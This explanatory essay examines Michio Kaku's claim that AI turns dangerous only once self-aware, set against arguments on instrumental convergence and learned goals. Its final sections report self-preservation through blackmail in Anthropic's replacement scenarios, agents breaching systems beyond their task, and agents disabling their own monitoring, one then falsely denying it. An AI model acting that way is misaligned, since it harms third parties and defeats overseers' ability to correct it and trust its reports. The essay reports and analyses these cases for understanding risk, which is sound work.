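# Michio Kaku's view that AI becomes dangerous only once it is self-aware

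## What Kaku has said, from 2010 to 2026

Michio Kaku (born 1947) is an American theoretical physicist and popular-science author. He holds the Henry Semat Chair in theoretical physics at the City College of New York. His best-known research is in string field theory, a formulation of string theory that he and Keiji Kikkawa introduced in 1974. Most people know him from television, from bestsellers about the future such as *Physics of the Future* (2011) and *The Future of the Mind* (2014), and from a radio show that reaches about 100 stations a week, according to Big Think's *Michio Kaku*. He is not an AI researcher, but he has been answering questions about the dangers of AI since at least 2010, before audiences that few AI researchers reach.

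Kaku says that machines today have roughly the intelligence of an insect, and that they will become dangerous when they become self-aware, which he expects at about the intelligence of a monkey. He says people will then be able to protect themselves with a chip in a machine's "brain" that shuts it off. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, disagree most with his claim about self-awareness. They argue that a capable system can be dangerous without being self-aware.

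### From insects to self-awareness, 2010 to 2018

In September 2010 an interviewer for Big Think, a website of short talks by experts, asked Kaku whether he believed in the coming singularity, the hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence. He did not commit himself, saying that AI experts at a recent conference had given dates from 20 to 1,000 years away and that some had said never. His own doubts were about hardware. The confident forecasters relied on Moore's law, the observation that computer power doubles about every 18 months, but he thought this growth would soon end because transistors would get so small that they overheated and leaked electrons. Engineers might replace silicon with optical, quantum or DNA computers, he said, but none of these was ready. With those caveats, he said machines were as smart as insects and would later be as smart as mice, then dogs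 and cats, and by the end of the century, "who knows", monkeys.

Kaku said he worried about the monkey because monkeys "can formulate their own plans", strategies and goals, and "they don't have to listen to you". He did not give self-awareness as the reason. A robot that wakes up in a laboratory and announces that it is aware also comes up in the interview, but as other people's picture of 2029. Kaku was already talking about the chip, which would shut robots off "if they get murderous thoughts". He compared it to Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws", fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people.

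Kaku's explanation for the danger of AI changed to self-awareness in 2017, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX argued publicly about AI. Zuckerberg expected it to make society richer, while Musk thought it could threaten human existence. Kaku discussed the argument on CNN International that July, according to the *Artificial Intelligence* page of the Official Website of Dr. Michio Kaku. He thought Zuckerberg was right about the coming decades and Musk was right about the long run. He said the "tipping point" between the two periods would come when robots became self-aware, "late in this century".

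Kaku's book *The Future of Humanity* (February 2018) reaches the same verdict and explains more of the reasoning. In an excerpt, *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, he writes that robots do not know they are robots and simply accept the goals that programmers choose for them. One day they may be able to form their own goals, and they could become a danger if they realise that these differ from what people want. Nobody knows when this will happen, he writes, but robots may be self-aware by the end of the century. The question matters to him partly because he expects people to depend on robots to maintain settlements on the Moon and Mars. He defines self-awareness, following his own theory of consciousness, as the ability to place oneself in a model of the future that serves one's goal.

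In that chain of reasoning the harm comes from the diverging goals, as it did in 2010. Self-awareness matters because it lets a machine have goals of its own. Kaku asserts this link between self-awareness and goals more than he argues for it, and most of his disagreement with AI safety researchers is about whether it holds.

Kaku gave a shorter version of the argument to a wider public in interviews around the book's publication. In *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts*, Rivers (2018) reported for the *Daily Star* on a Reddit question session in which someone asked him whether AI would make human labour and intelligence obsolete. Kaku replied that robots had "the intelligence of a bug" and could "barely walk across a room". Picking up garbage, fixing a toilet and solving a crime were all far beyond them. At monkey level they "might become dangerous and even replace humans",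 so they would need the chip. He allowed that robots would one day get round any fail-safe, and thought people should merge with them when that happened.

In Hiraga's interview for the *Pacific Citizen* newspaper, *Dr. Michio Kaku and What's Next for Humanity*, the insect was a cockroach. *Michio Kaku foretells humanity's extraordinary future*, Freeman's NBC News interview from the same year, has his clearest statement of how the animals relate to self-awareness. He said that a robot as smart as a monkey is dangerous because it is self-aware, which he described as knowing that it is not human. For Kaku, then, a robot becomes self-aware when it reaches a monkey's level of intelligence. He told Creighton, in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, that robots like those in the *Terminator* films were a remote prospect, "so I'm not worried".

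Sputnik's *By the End of This Century Robots Could Become Self-Aware* (2018) quotes Kaku at an economic forum in Russia that May. For the coming decades, he said, "I see no need for a fail-safe system", because robots do not know that they are robots and are merely servants. If machines cannot turn on people before they are self-aware, and self-awareness is most of a century away, then people building AI now can postpone work on shutting it down.

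### After ChatGPT

Within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, the public argument about AI had moved from robots to programs that write. Fareed Zakaria asked Kaku about chatbots in a television interview that CNN (2023) broadcast on 13 August. Kaku said the media were "hyperventilating". He thought chatbots would raise productivity, but that people were dwelling on the negative side out of a fear based on a misunderstanding of what a chatbot is. He called it "a glorified tape recorder", which splices together snippets that humans have put on the web and passes off the result as its own creation. He said it cannot tell truth from falsehood, so a human has to make that judgement.

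The tape recorder is a poor description of how these systems work. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, computes how likely each possible next word is, using billions of numerical parameters adjusted during training on web text. It does not look up stretches of that text and join them together. Kaku was partly right, since a model can recite passages that appeared often in its training text and can produce falsehoods as fluently as facts. But unlike a tape recorder, it can also produce a plan or working computer code that nobody has written before, and those are the outputs that matter for the question of danger.

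With Zakaria, he wanted to talk about quantum computing, the subject of his new book, and did not bring up animals, self-awareness or the chip. He presented quantum computing as the third stage of computing, after analog and digital, and warned that Silicon Valley "could become a rust belt" if it failed to make the transition. He had used the same phrase to Big Think in 2010, when he put the end of the silicon era 10 to 15 years away, and again to Hiraga in 2018. Kaku has mostly seen progress in computing as progress in what computers are made of, which probably helps to explain why a new kind of software, running on ordinary silicon chips, changed his forecast so little.

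By December 2025, Kaku sounded less dismissive. His official website announced a Fox News appearance that month with the phrase "double-edged sword" and described AI as equally a threat and an opportunity.

His fullest recent remarks come from the 21 May 2026 episode of *The Diary of a CEO*, the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast. Shortform's summary of the episode, *World-Renowned Physicist* (2026), lists aliens, the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption, and whether AI can be truly creative or only recognise patterns. Kaku repeated the comparison with insects while discussing what AI can do. He now placed the danger "maybe in the next century" and proposed merging with the machines to deal with it. He did not mention the chip when discussing AI. The Official Website of Dr. Michio Kaku linked to the interview the next day and had added nothing newer by mid-July 2026.

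### How far the forecast has moved

Set side by side, his dates look like this:

| When he spoke | Where | When machines become dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Big Think | "probably by the end of the century" |
| 2017 | On the Musk and Zuckerberg dispute | "late in this century" |
| February 2018 | Reddit, as Rivers reported | "near the end of the century" |
| 2018 | Interview with Hiraga | "by the end of the century, perhaps", and also "perhaps a century away" |
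| 2018 | Interview with Creighton | not for "another hundred years" |
| May 2018 | Interview with Sputnik | "by the end of this century" |
| May 2026 | *The Diary of a CEO* | "maybe in the next century" |

The move from this century to the next is smaller than it looks, because Kaku's dates were always loose. A hundred years from 2018 is already 2118, and Hiraga, in a question to Kaku about *The Future of Humanity*, gave the book's date for self-aware robots as the end of this century "or early next". The end of the century was 90 years off in 2010, and the start of the next one was about 75 years off in 2026, though "maybe" allows for a much later date. By Kaku's estimates, then, sixteen years of AI development have brought the danger little closer, if at all.

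On Kaku's scale, machines were still at insect level in 2026, as they had been in 2010 and 2018. This alone does not contradict his forecast. In his 2010 version, machines progress from insect to mouse, then to dog or cat, and then to monkey. If these three steps were evenly spaced over 90 years, each would take about 30 years, so machines could spend sixteen years at insect level and still be on schedule. However, the forecast depends heavily on whether "insect" is a fair description of the machines of 2026.

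Kaku may have changed his remedy because he changed his date for the danger. In 2018 he told Freeman that the chip would be enough for this century, and that people should merge with robots in the next, once robots were able to remove it. If the danger arrives only in the next century, the chip would never be useful, and only merging would remain. He may have reasoned this way in 2026, or he may not have thought of the chip that day. His timetable for merging was never firm either. On Reddit, also in 2018, he had put it "centuries from now".

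### What the thesis leaves out

Kaku believes that AI can be dangerous before it is self-aware. "The only immediate danger is automatic killing machines," he told Creighton at the World Government Summit in 2018. By Creighton's account, he had been warning about military drones for years. Kaku explained that a human now supervises the drone and tells it which target to kill, but a future drone will recognise the human form and have permission to fire on it. If a mistake or a short circuit then occurred, the drone would keep shooting people whatever its instructions, even if it were not self-aware.

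His list of catastrophes has also grown. When Hiraga asked in 2018 what might drive humanity extinct, the self-inflicted disasters he named were global warming, nuclear proliferation and germ warfare. In May 2026 he included AI, with a "perhaps", among the things that could destroy humanity. His thesis concerns only machines that turn on people of their own accord. He grants that a machine can kill through a malfunction, so examples of faulty weapons do not count against him. A counterexample would have to be a machine that works as built, acts against the people responsible for it, and is not self-aware.

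AI safety researchers think such machines are possible, and they describe the danger in terms of goals. A goal-directed system selects its actions by whether they bring about some outcome, and its goal is misaligned if it differs from what the system's makers or users want. Neither definition requires the system to know what it is or to experience anything. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known short statement of this view in a Reddit session in October 2015. He was replying to a teacher whose AI classes kept ending in what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation", as Tegmark (2015) relates in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking answered, in the text that the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) reproduces. He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but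 floods an anthill because it stands where the water has to go. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, has a similar worry about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. He said on a World Economic Forum podcast that people cannot check every step such agents take and "may end up with really dangerous systems", though he would rather avoid the word "consciousness". Kaku and these critics agree that AI becomes dangerous when a machine's goals conflict with people's interests. Kaku thinks a machine has to become self-aware before that can happen. The critics think its makers can give it the wrong goal by mistake, and that it then needs only to be good at pursuing that goal to be dangerous.

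## Comparing machines with insects, mice and monkeys

Kaku uses a scale of animals, from insects up to monkeys, to estimate when AI will become dangerous. In some interviews he added rabbits. A machine at insect level senses its surroundings but does not understand them. He told Big Think in 2010 that robots "see better than us" but pick out lines, circles and squares without recognizing the chairs, tables and people in front of them. A machine at monkey level makes its own plans and knows that it is not human, so it could have goals its owner does not share and work out how to achieve them.

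Kaku says much less about the animals in between. When he first set out the scale for Big Think, he named mice, dogs and cats without explaining what each could do that the one before could not, so it is hard to tell when a machine has moved up the scale.

Kaku's evidence that machines are still at the bottom of the scale comes mostly from everyday physical tasks. In 2010 he said that the most advanced robots, some of them from Japan and MIT, took "about six hours to walk across the room", and he compared them to a "lobotomized" cockroach. In 2018 his examples were picking up garbage and fixing a toilet. All of these tasks require a body, but Kaku uses them to judge AI as a whole.

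### Why Kaku expected slow progress

Kaku's cockroach comparison goes back to *Technological Notes*, an article he wrote for The Independent in the late 1990s. His credit line there mentions his 1997 book *Visions*. He rated the rover then on Mars, presumably Sojourner, which landed in July 1997, below a healthy cockroach, which at least knows to flee when someone spots it on the kitchen table. He joked that if a Martian swatted the rover with a tentacle, the rover would need several hours to realise that the tentacle was not a rock.

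Kaku was answering experts who expected robots to surpass human intelligence by 2050. He agreed that if Moore's law held, chips would match the brain's processing speed by about then. But he thought the law would fail by 2020, when transistors would be too small for silicon to remain stable. He also thought computers lacked common sense, such as that water is wet or that mothers are older than their children, because people learn these things from experience and computers have none. He cited an estimate that a robot would need several hundred million statements like these to reason like a child.

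By 2010 Kaku had moved his estimate for the end of silicon to between 2020 and 2025. He called quantum computing "the wildcard" because it could change AI completely, but he did not expect it soon. At the time, the record calculation on a quantum computer was three times five, done with five atoms, and a passing truck could ruin it.

Neither obstacle held AI back in the way he expected. Chipmakers found it harder to shrink transistors, but AI developers got the computing power they needed by running thousands of silicon chips in parallel. Language models then learned facts like the ones on Kaku's list from ordinary text, so nobody had to write out hundreds of millions of statements. In the *Independent* article he predicted that by 2050 people would talk to computers in "a highly stylised and simple English", but they were using normal English decades earlier. His prediction that there would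 be no robot butlers or maids by 2050 has held up much better.

### Originality and long tasks

Steven Bartlett objected to the insect comparison on *The Diary of a CEO* in May 2026. He said current models were at PhD level, and he described agents that plan and carry out tasks. Kaku answered that these systems are "programmed" and not original, and that no robot can go to the supermarket and buy eggs.

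The word "programmed" is misleading, because developers write the procedure that trains a language model, but nobody writes the rules by which it answers a question. Kaku may mean only that people decide what to train a model for, which is true, but they cannot tell in advance what it will produce.

Six months after the interview, a model helped produce something certainly original, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community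 certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have pieced the proof together from copies on the web, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Kaku could fairly point out that a human expert guided the approach. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

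The best evidence on Bartlett's point about agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run a model on the same tasks. They then estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model's chance of success drops to one half. A horizon of ten hours therefore refers to tasks that take a person ten hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

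The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's new measurements that November. By then, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information for that figure. Faisal also reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The exact lengths are uncertain: *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for one model released early that year, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time is more certain. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the recorded times for people to finish the tasks, the horizons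 could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

Bartlett's "PhD level" also needs qualifying, because models do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. Faisal also reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations its staff could use, and the staff found none good enough. The best attempts were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index. These results count against treating a model as a finished researcher, but they don't support the insect comparison, because the models were being compared with professional staff.

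### What robots can do in late 2026

Kaku's point about the eggs is much better supported. Robots no longer need six hours to cross a room. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University describes the race in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), but he thinks laundry is a better test. A running track is predictable, whereas a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and it changes shape as soon as the robot picks it up. No robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to folding and ironing the clothes.

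Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested leading language models on similar chores in November. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practised five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and most could usually play a given melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across all tasks.

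Robots with software built for them do better. In September the California company Figure sent its humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). A Chinese report on the test, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), puts the count at 237 successes out of 420. These are the company's own figures, and a household robot that fails nearly half the time is not much use. Still, the same hardware had a success rate of only 9% without the company's large dataset of human behaviour. If more data can make that much difference, robots may soon become less clumsy.

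A trip to buy eggs would combine many of these difficulties. The robot would have to get through streets and a crowded shop, find the right shelf and bring the eggs home unbroken. Nothing in these results suggests that a robot could do this dependably, and Kaku's example is reasonable.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is that what is easy for animals can be hard for machines, and the reverse. Machines that can help make mathematical discoveries but cannot load a washing machine are an extreme case. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University, whose robotics researchers Kaku had singled out for criticism in the *Independent*. Moravec explained the paradox by evolution in *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 2008). For hundreds of millions of years, animals had to find food and escape predators, so their brains became very good at recognising things and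 moving around. Arithmetic made no difference to survival, so people do it slowly, with brain tissue that evolved for other purposes, while computers do it easily. Seeing and walking feel easy to people because so much of the brain is devoted to them.

Moravec nevertheless had an animal scale of his own, and he worked it out in far more detail than Kaku. He began with the retina, where a patch of nerve tissue weighing 0.02 grams detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as that patch, which gives roughly 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. He then forecast four generations of robots:

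| Level | Instructions per second | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20 billion | Carry out simple chores, handling only what its program covers |
| Mouse | 100 billion | Learn from success and failure |
| Monkey | 5 trillion | Rehearse actions in a simulation of the world that includes itself |
| Human | 100 trillion | Reason abstractly and generalise |

Moravec thought the monkey's simulation would provide "a kind of consciousness", which is close to Kaku's idea of what a monkey-level machine would have. Moravec's table also gives a reason for each step, which Kaku does not. But Moravec assumed that robots would gain their abilities in roughly the order that animals did, with abstract reasoning last. Abstract reasoning has instead come early, in software with no body. A lack of computing power does not explain why the other abilities have taken longer, since by a rough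 count of operations a single modern AI chip exceeds Moravec's figure for the human brain.

Kaku's argument also assumes that machines gain abilities in the same order as animals. He reasons that a machine that cannot do a cockroach's work must be far from doing a monkey's, and so far from being dangerous. The inference works for animals, because any monkey that can plan can also cross a room and recognise a chair, but it fails for AI. An AI agent that completes a day's worth of software work has to form a plan and revise it when something goes wrong, which is part of what Kaku said made monkeys dangerous. He could reply that people still give the agent its goal. Whether a machine needs self-awareness to have a goal of its own is a separate question, which a robot's failure to buy eggs cannot settle. Ranking machines on a single scale from insects to monkeys also cannot show when they will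 become dangerous.

Kaku could also defend the egg example by arguing that a machine's lack of physical skill limits the harm it can do on its own. This is a serious argument, because AI systems run in data centres that people build, repair and supply with electricity. A machine that cannot load a dishwasher cannot take over that work, so a system that turned against people would still depend on them.

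But software can get physical work done through people and machines. An agent with a web browser and a means of payment can order the eggs, and a person will deliver them. It can also send messages, write code and operate equipment connected to a network. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude, Anthropic's language model, has planned a route for a Mars rover, the kind of machine that Kaku once ranked below a cockroach.

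A poor grasp of the physical world also doesn't make a machine safe. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues put Claude models in control of a simulated robot, the models often misread what was around them, much as Kaku said of robots in 2010. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers had designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary use. The same models almost always behaved well when the researchers described the situations to them in text.

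Weak robotics therefore mainly affects how long an AI system would need human help. It would delay a machine that had to replace the people who keep it running, but would do little to stop one that could cause harm through a computer network or persuade someone to act for it.

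## Does danger require self-awareness?

### The space-time theory of consciousness

Kaku's definition of self-awareness is part of a theory of consciousness he developed for *The Future of the Mind*, which he called the "space-time theory of consciousness" in *Future Minded* (2014). On this theory, a system is conscious if it uses feedback loops to model its surroundings in space, in relation to others and in time, in order to achieve a goal. In a feedback loop, a system measures something and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, as a thermostat does with temperature.

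Kaku borrowed the structure from physics. A physicist works out where a particle is and how it interacts with other particles, then runs the motion forward in time. Kaku told the magazine Nautilus that he had applied the same method to minds, which gave him these levels:

| Level | What the system models | Kaku's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few quantities, such as temperature or light | Thermostats, flowers |
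| 1 | Its position in space | Insects, reptiles, today's robots |
| 2 | Its relations with others in its group | Wolves, monkeys |
| 3 | The future | Humans |

Under Kaku's theory, a system with more feedback loops is more conscious than others at its level. In *The Future of Humanity*, he gives a thermostat one unit of consciousness and a flower perhaps ten. He calls the theory testable and quantifiable, but loops are easy to count only in simple devices. It is unclear what would count as a single loop in a language model with billions of parameters.

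Kaku told Nautilus that self-awareness is "when you put yourself in that model". His example of a machine without it was Watson, the IBM program that beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson did not know that it was a computer, what a human was, or that it had won. He also told Big Think that robots can simulate the future in one direction, such as airflow over an aeroplane wing, while people see it "in all directions".

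This theory does not fit Kaku's animal scale. He expects robots to become dangerous when they are as smart as monkeys, because they will then be self-aware. But under the theory, monkeys are at Level 2 and only humans model the future. Kaku also writes that all animals live only in the present. If self-awareness means placing oneself in a model of the future, a robot with a monkey's mind would not be self-aware. Perhaps he uses "monkey" loosely to mean a machine that can plan.

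Kaku also treats three descriptions of the dangerous machine as equivalent: it knows that it is not human, it forms its own goals, and it simulates a future that includes itself. These abilities can occur separately. A rat looks for food without knowing that it is a rat. A chess program looks many moves ahead without representing itself. Developers train language models to answer that they are AIs when asked, but producing that answer does not give a model a goal.

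None of these abilities is phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. Kaku thinks the question of whether machines have experiences will fade away. When Nautilus asked him about the sensation of redness, he said that a robot would one day talk about redness better than any human poet, and that whether it really understood redness would then be irrelevant. *The mind of Michio Kaku*, a review of the book in Cosmos, says the theory leaves out thoughts and experience.

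AI researchers more often discuss situational awareness, a model's usable knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. A model can have this whether or not it has experiences, and researchers can test for it. Situational awareness covers much of what Kaku found missing in Watson.

### Kaku's argument and its best support

Kaku has never set his argument out formally, but it seems to run like this:

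1. A machine that is not self-aware does only what people programmed it to do.
2. Self-awareness lets a machine form its own goals.
3. A machine whose goals differ from people's is dangerous.

Kaku concludes that machines become dangerous when they become self-aware. This conclusion depends mostly on his claim about programming. If a machine could acquire a conflicting goal without becoming self-aware, it could still be dangerous, even if self-awareness also led to new goals.

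The philosopher John Searle made the strongest case for the claim about programming in a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Searle distinguished things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks from things that exist only because people interpret them in a certain way. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2. The machine changes some electrical states, and only a human reader makes the result an addition. Searle took the same view of a computer's supposed wants. He wrote that superintelligent computers would not rise up by themselves because they have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard (2014), *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). Levine explains in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that the remaining danger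 is that people will misuse computers.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued from evolution instead. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they wrote that animals evolved a survival instinct, which leads to the urge to dominate others, and that AI lacks this urge because it did not evolve. They added that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do" (reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*). LeCun later told TIME, in its interview *Yann LeCun*, that orangutans are intelligent but have no wish to dominate anyone because they are not a social species.

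These arguments support Kaku's view that today's machines are not dangerous, but they weaken his claim that self-aware machines would be. Searle thought that even a superintelligent computer would have no motives. If LeCun and Zador are right, a machine could be self-aware and still have no wish to harm anyone. Kaku's claim depends on self-awareness bringing new goals, and LeCun and Zador give no reason to think it would.

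### How a machine can get a goal that nobody chose

Searle's argument concerns what a machine's motives really are, but the harm a machine does depends on how it behaves. The physicist Max Tegmark therefore defines goals by behaviour in *Life 3.0*. He counts behaviour as goal-oriented if it is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause, and says that anything that behaves this way has a goal. He treats consciousness, which he defines as subjective experience, as a separate matter. He gives the example of someone chased by a heat-seeking missile, who would not be reassured to hear that machines cannot really have goals.

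The missile shows that a goal can be deadly without any conscious experience. This does not refute Kaku, because people gave the missile its target and he already worries about automatic weapons. His critics also have to explain how a machine without self-awareness could work against the people who built it.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, because certain means are useful for almost any goal. A system will probably fail at its goal if it is damaged or turned off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, money and energy, because they would improve its chances. His example was a chess-playing robot. Unless it was carefully designed, he thought, it would break into other machines and gather resources simply because this would help it win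 more games.

Bostrom, whom Kaku quotes in *The Future of Humanity*, turned this into two general theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have sensible or kindly aims. His instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including their own survival, better technology and more resources. LeCun and Zador's point about horns does not answer this argument, because Bostrom's machine has no urge to dominate anyone and takes control only where that helps it achieve another goal.

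Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the best-known example, a robot sent to fetch coffee. "It can't fetch the coffee if it's dead," he said in an interview that the blog Parlons Futur reproduces. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and a bystander will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the bystander alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it can stop the bystander first without penalty, its expected score is 1. Stopping the bystander is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero, and the calculation involves no fear or hatred.

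Kaku could answer that such a robot is already self-aware by his definition, because it has to foresee its own shutdown. That would be true of a robot that plans ahead, but one that learns by trial and error could reach the same behaviour without any model of itself. It would only have to learn that coffee arrives more often after it interferes with the bystander.

In the 2019 debate, LeCun replied to Russell that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be foolish enough to give it such a crude goal without safeguards. This is a fair objection to the coffee robot, whose designers wrote its goal down. Developers of modern AI have less control, because they reward a system for good results without writing the rules it follows. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the same point about language in a 2018 lecture.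 He said that a trained network has a lot of linguistic knowledge, but that this knowledge "wasn't put in by people" (quoted in Wright, 2026).

A system can learn a goal that nobody chose for it without being self-aware. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned the wrong goal.

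The claim that an unaware machine does only what people programmed it to do is therefore false. A system can learn a goal its makers did not intend, or pursue an intended goal by means they would have forbidden. Kaku's third premise still holds, and his critics rely on it too.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole Earth into computers to help it. Understanding AI reported that Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and Claude did not do this. Omohundro and Bostrom described what a system has reason to do if nothing else restrains it. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models act on such reasons, and how often.

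### What AI agents have done

Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments, *Agentic Misalignment*, in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The models usually refused harmful requests, but when they had no ethical way to reach their goals, some resorted to blackmail, at rates of up to 96%, or helped with corporate espionage.

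Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic agreed that it had set them up to limit the models' choices, as Fortune reports. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The models may also have imitated stories in which a cornered machine fights back, since their training text contains many of them. However, nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. Kaku's argument rules out such behaviour in machines that only follow their programming, so even a contrived example counts against it.

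In 2026, agents also caused trouble outside simulations. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

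In October, OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The problem also arose outside OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents internet access to test their hacking skills. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened security, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

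Like Russell's coffee robot, the agents in most of these incidents seem to have pursued their tasks by means that nobody had allowed. The incidents do not show that any agent had decided to turn on humanity. Kaku might call them malfunctions, like the short circuit in his example of a runaway drone, but breaking into a website takes a series of steps, each of which has to work before the next is possible. An agent that manages it is using skills its developers trained into it. In that sense the agents were working well, even though they were acting against their operators' wishes.

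### Are current models already self-aware?

These agents are counterexamples to Kaku's whole thesis only if they are not self-aware, and some evidence suggests that current models are, at least partly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect their own internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced inside a model, then added that pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when he had added nothing. It often did so before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. The success rate is poor and the experiment does not show that the model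 experiences anything, but the model had some access to its own workings, which Watson did not.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspected a test everywhere would also score highly, so the figure shows situational awareness only if the suspicion is much rarer in ordinary use. Either way, it shows that the model considers what its circumstances might be.

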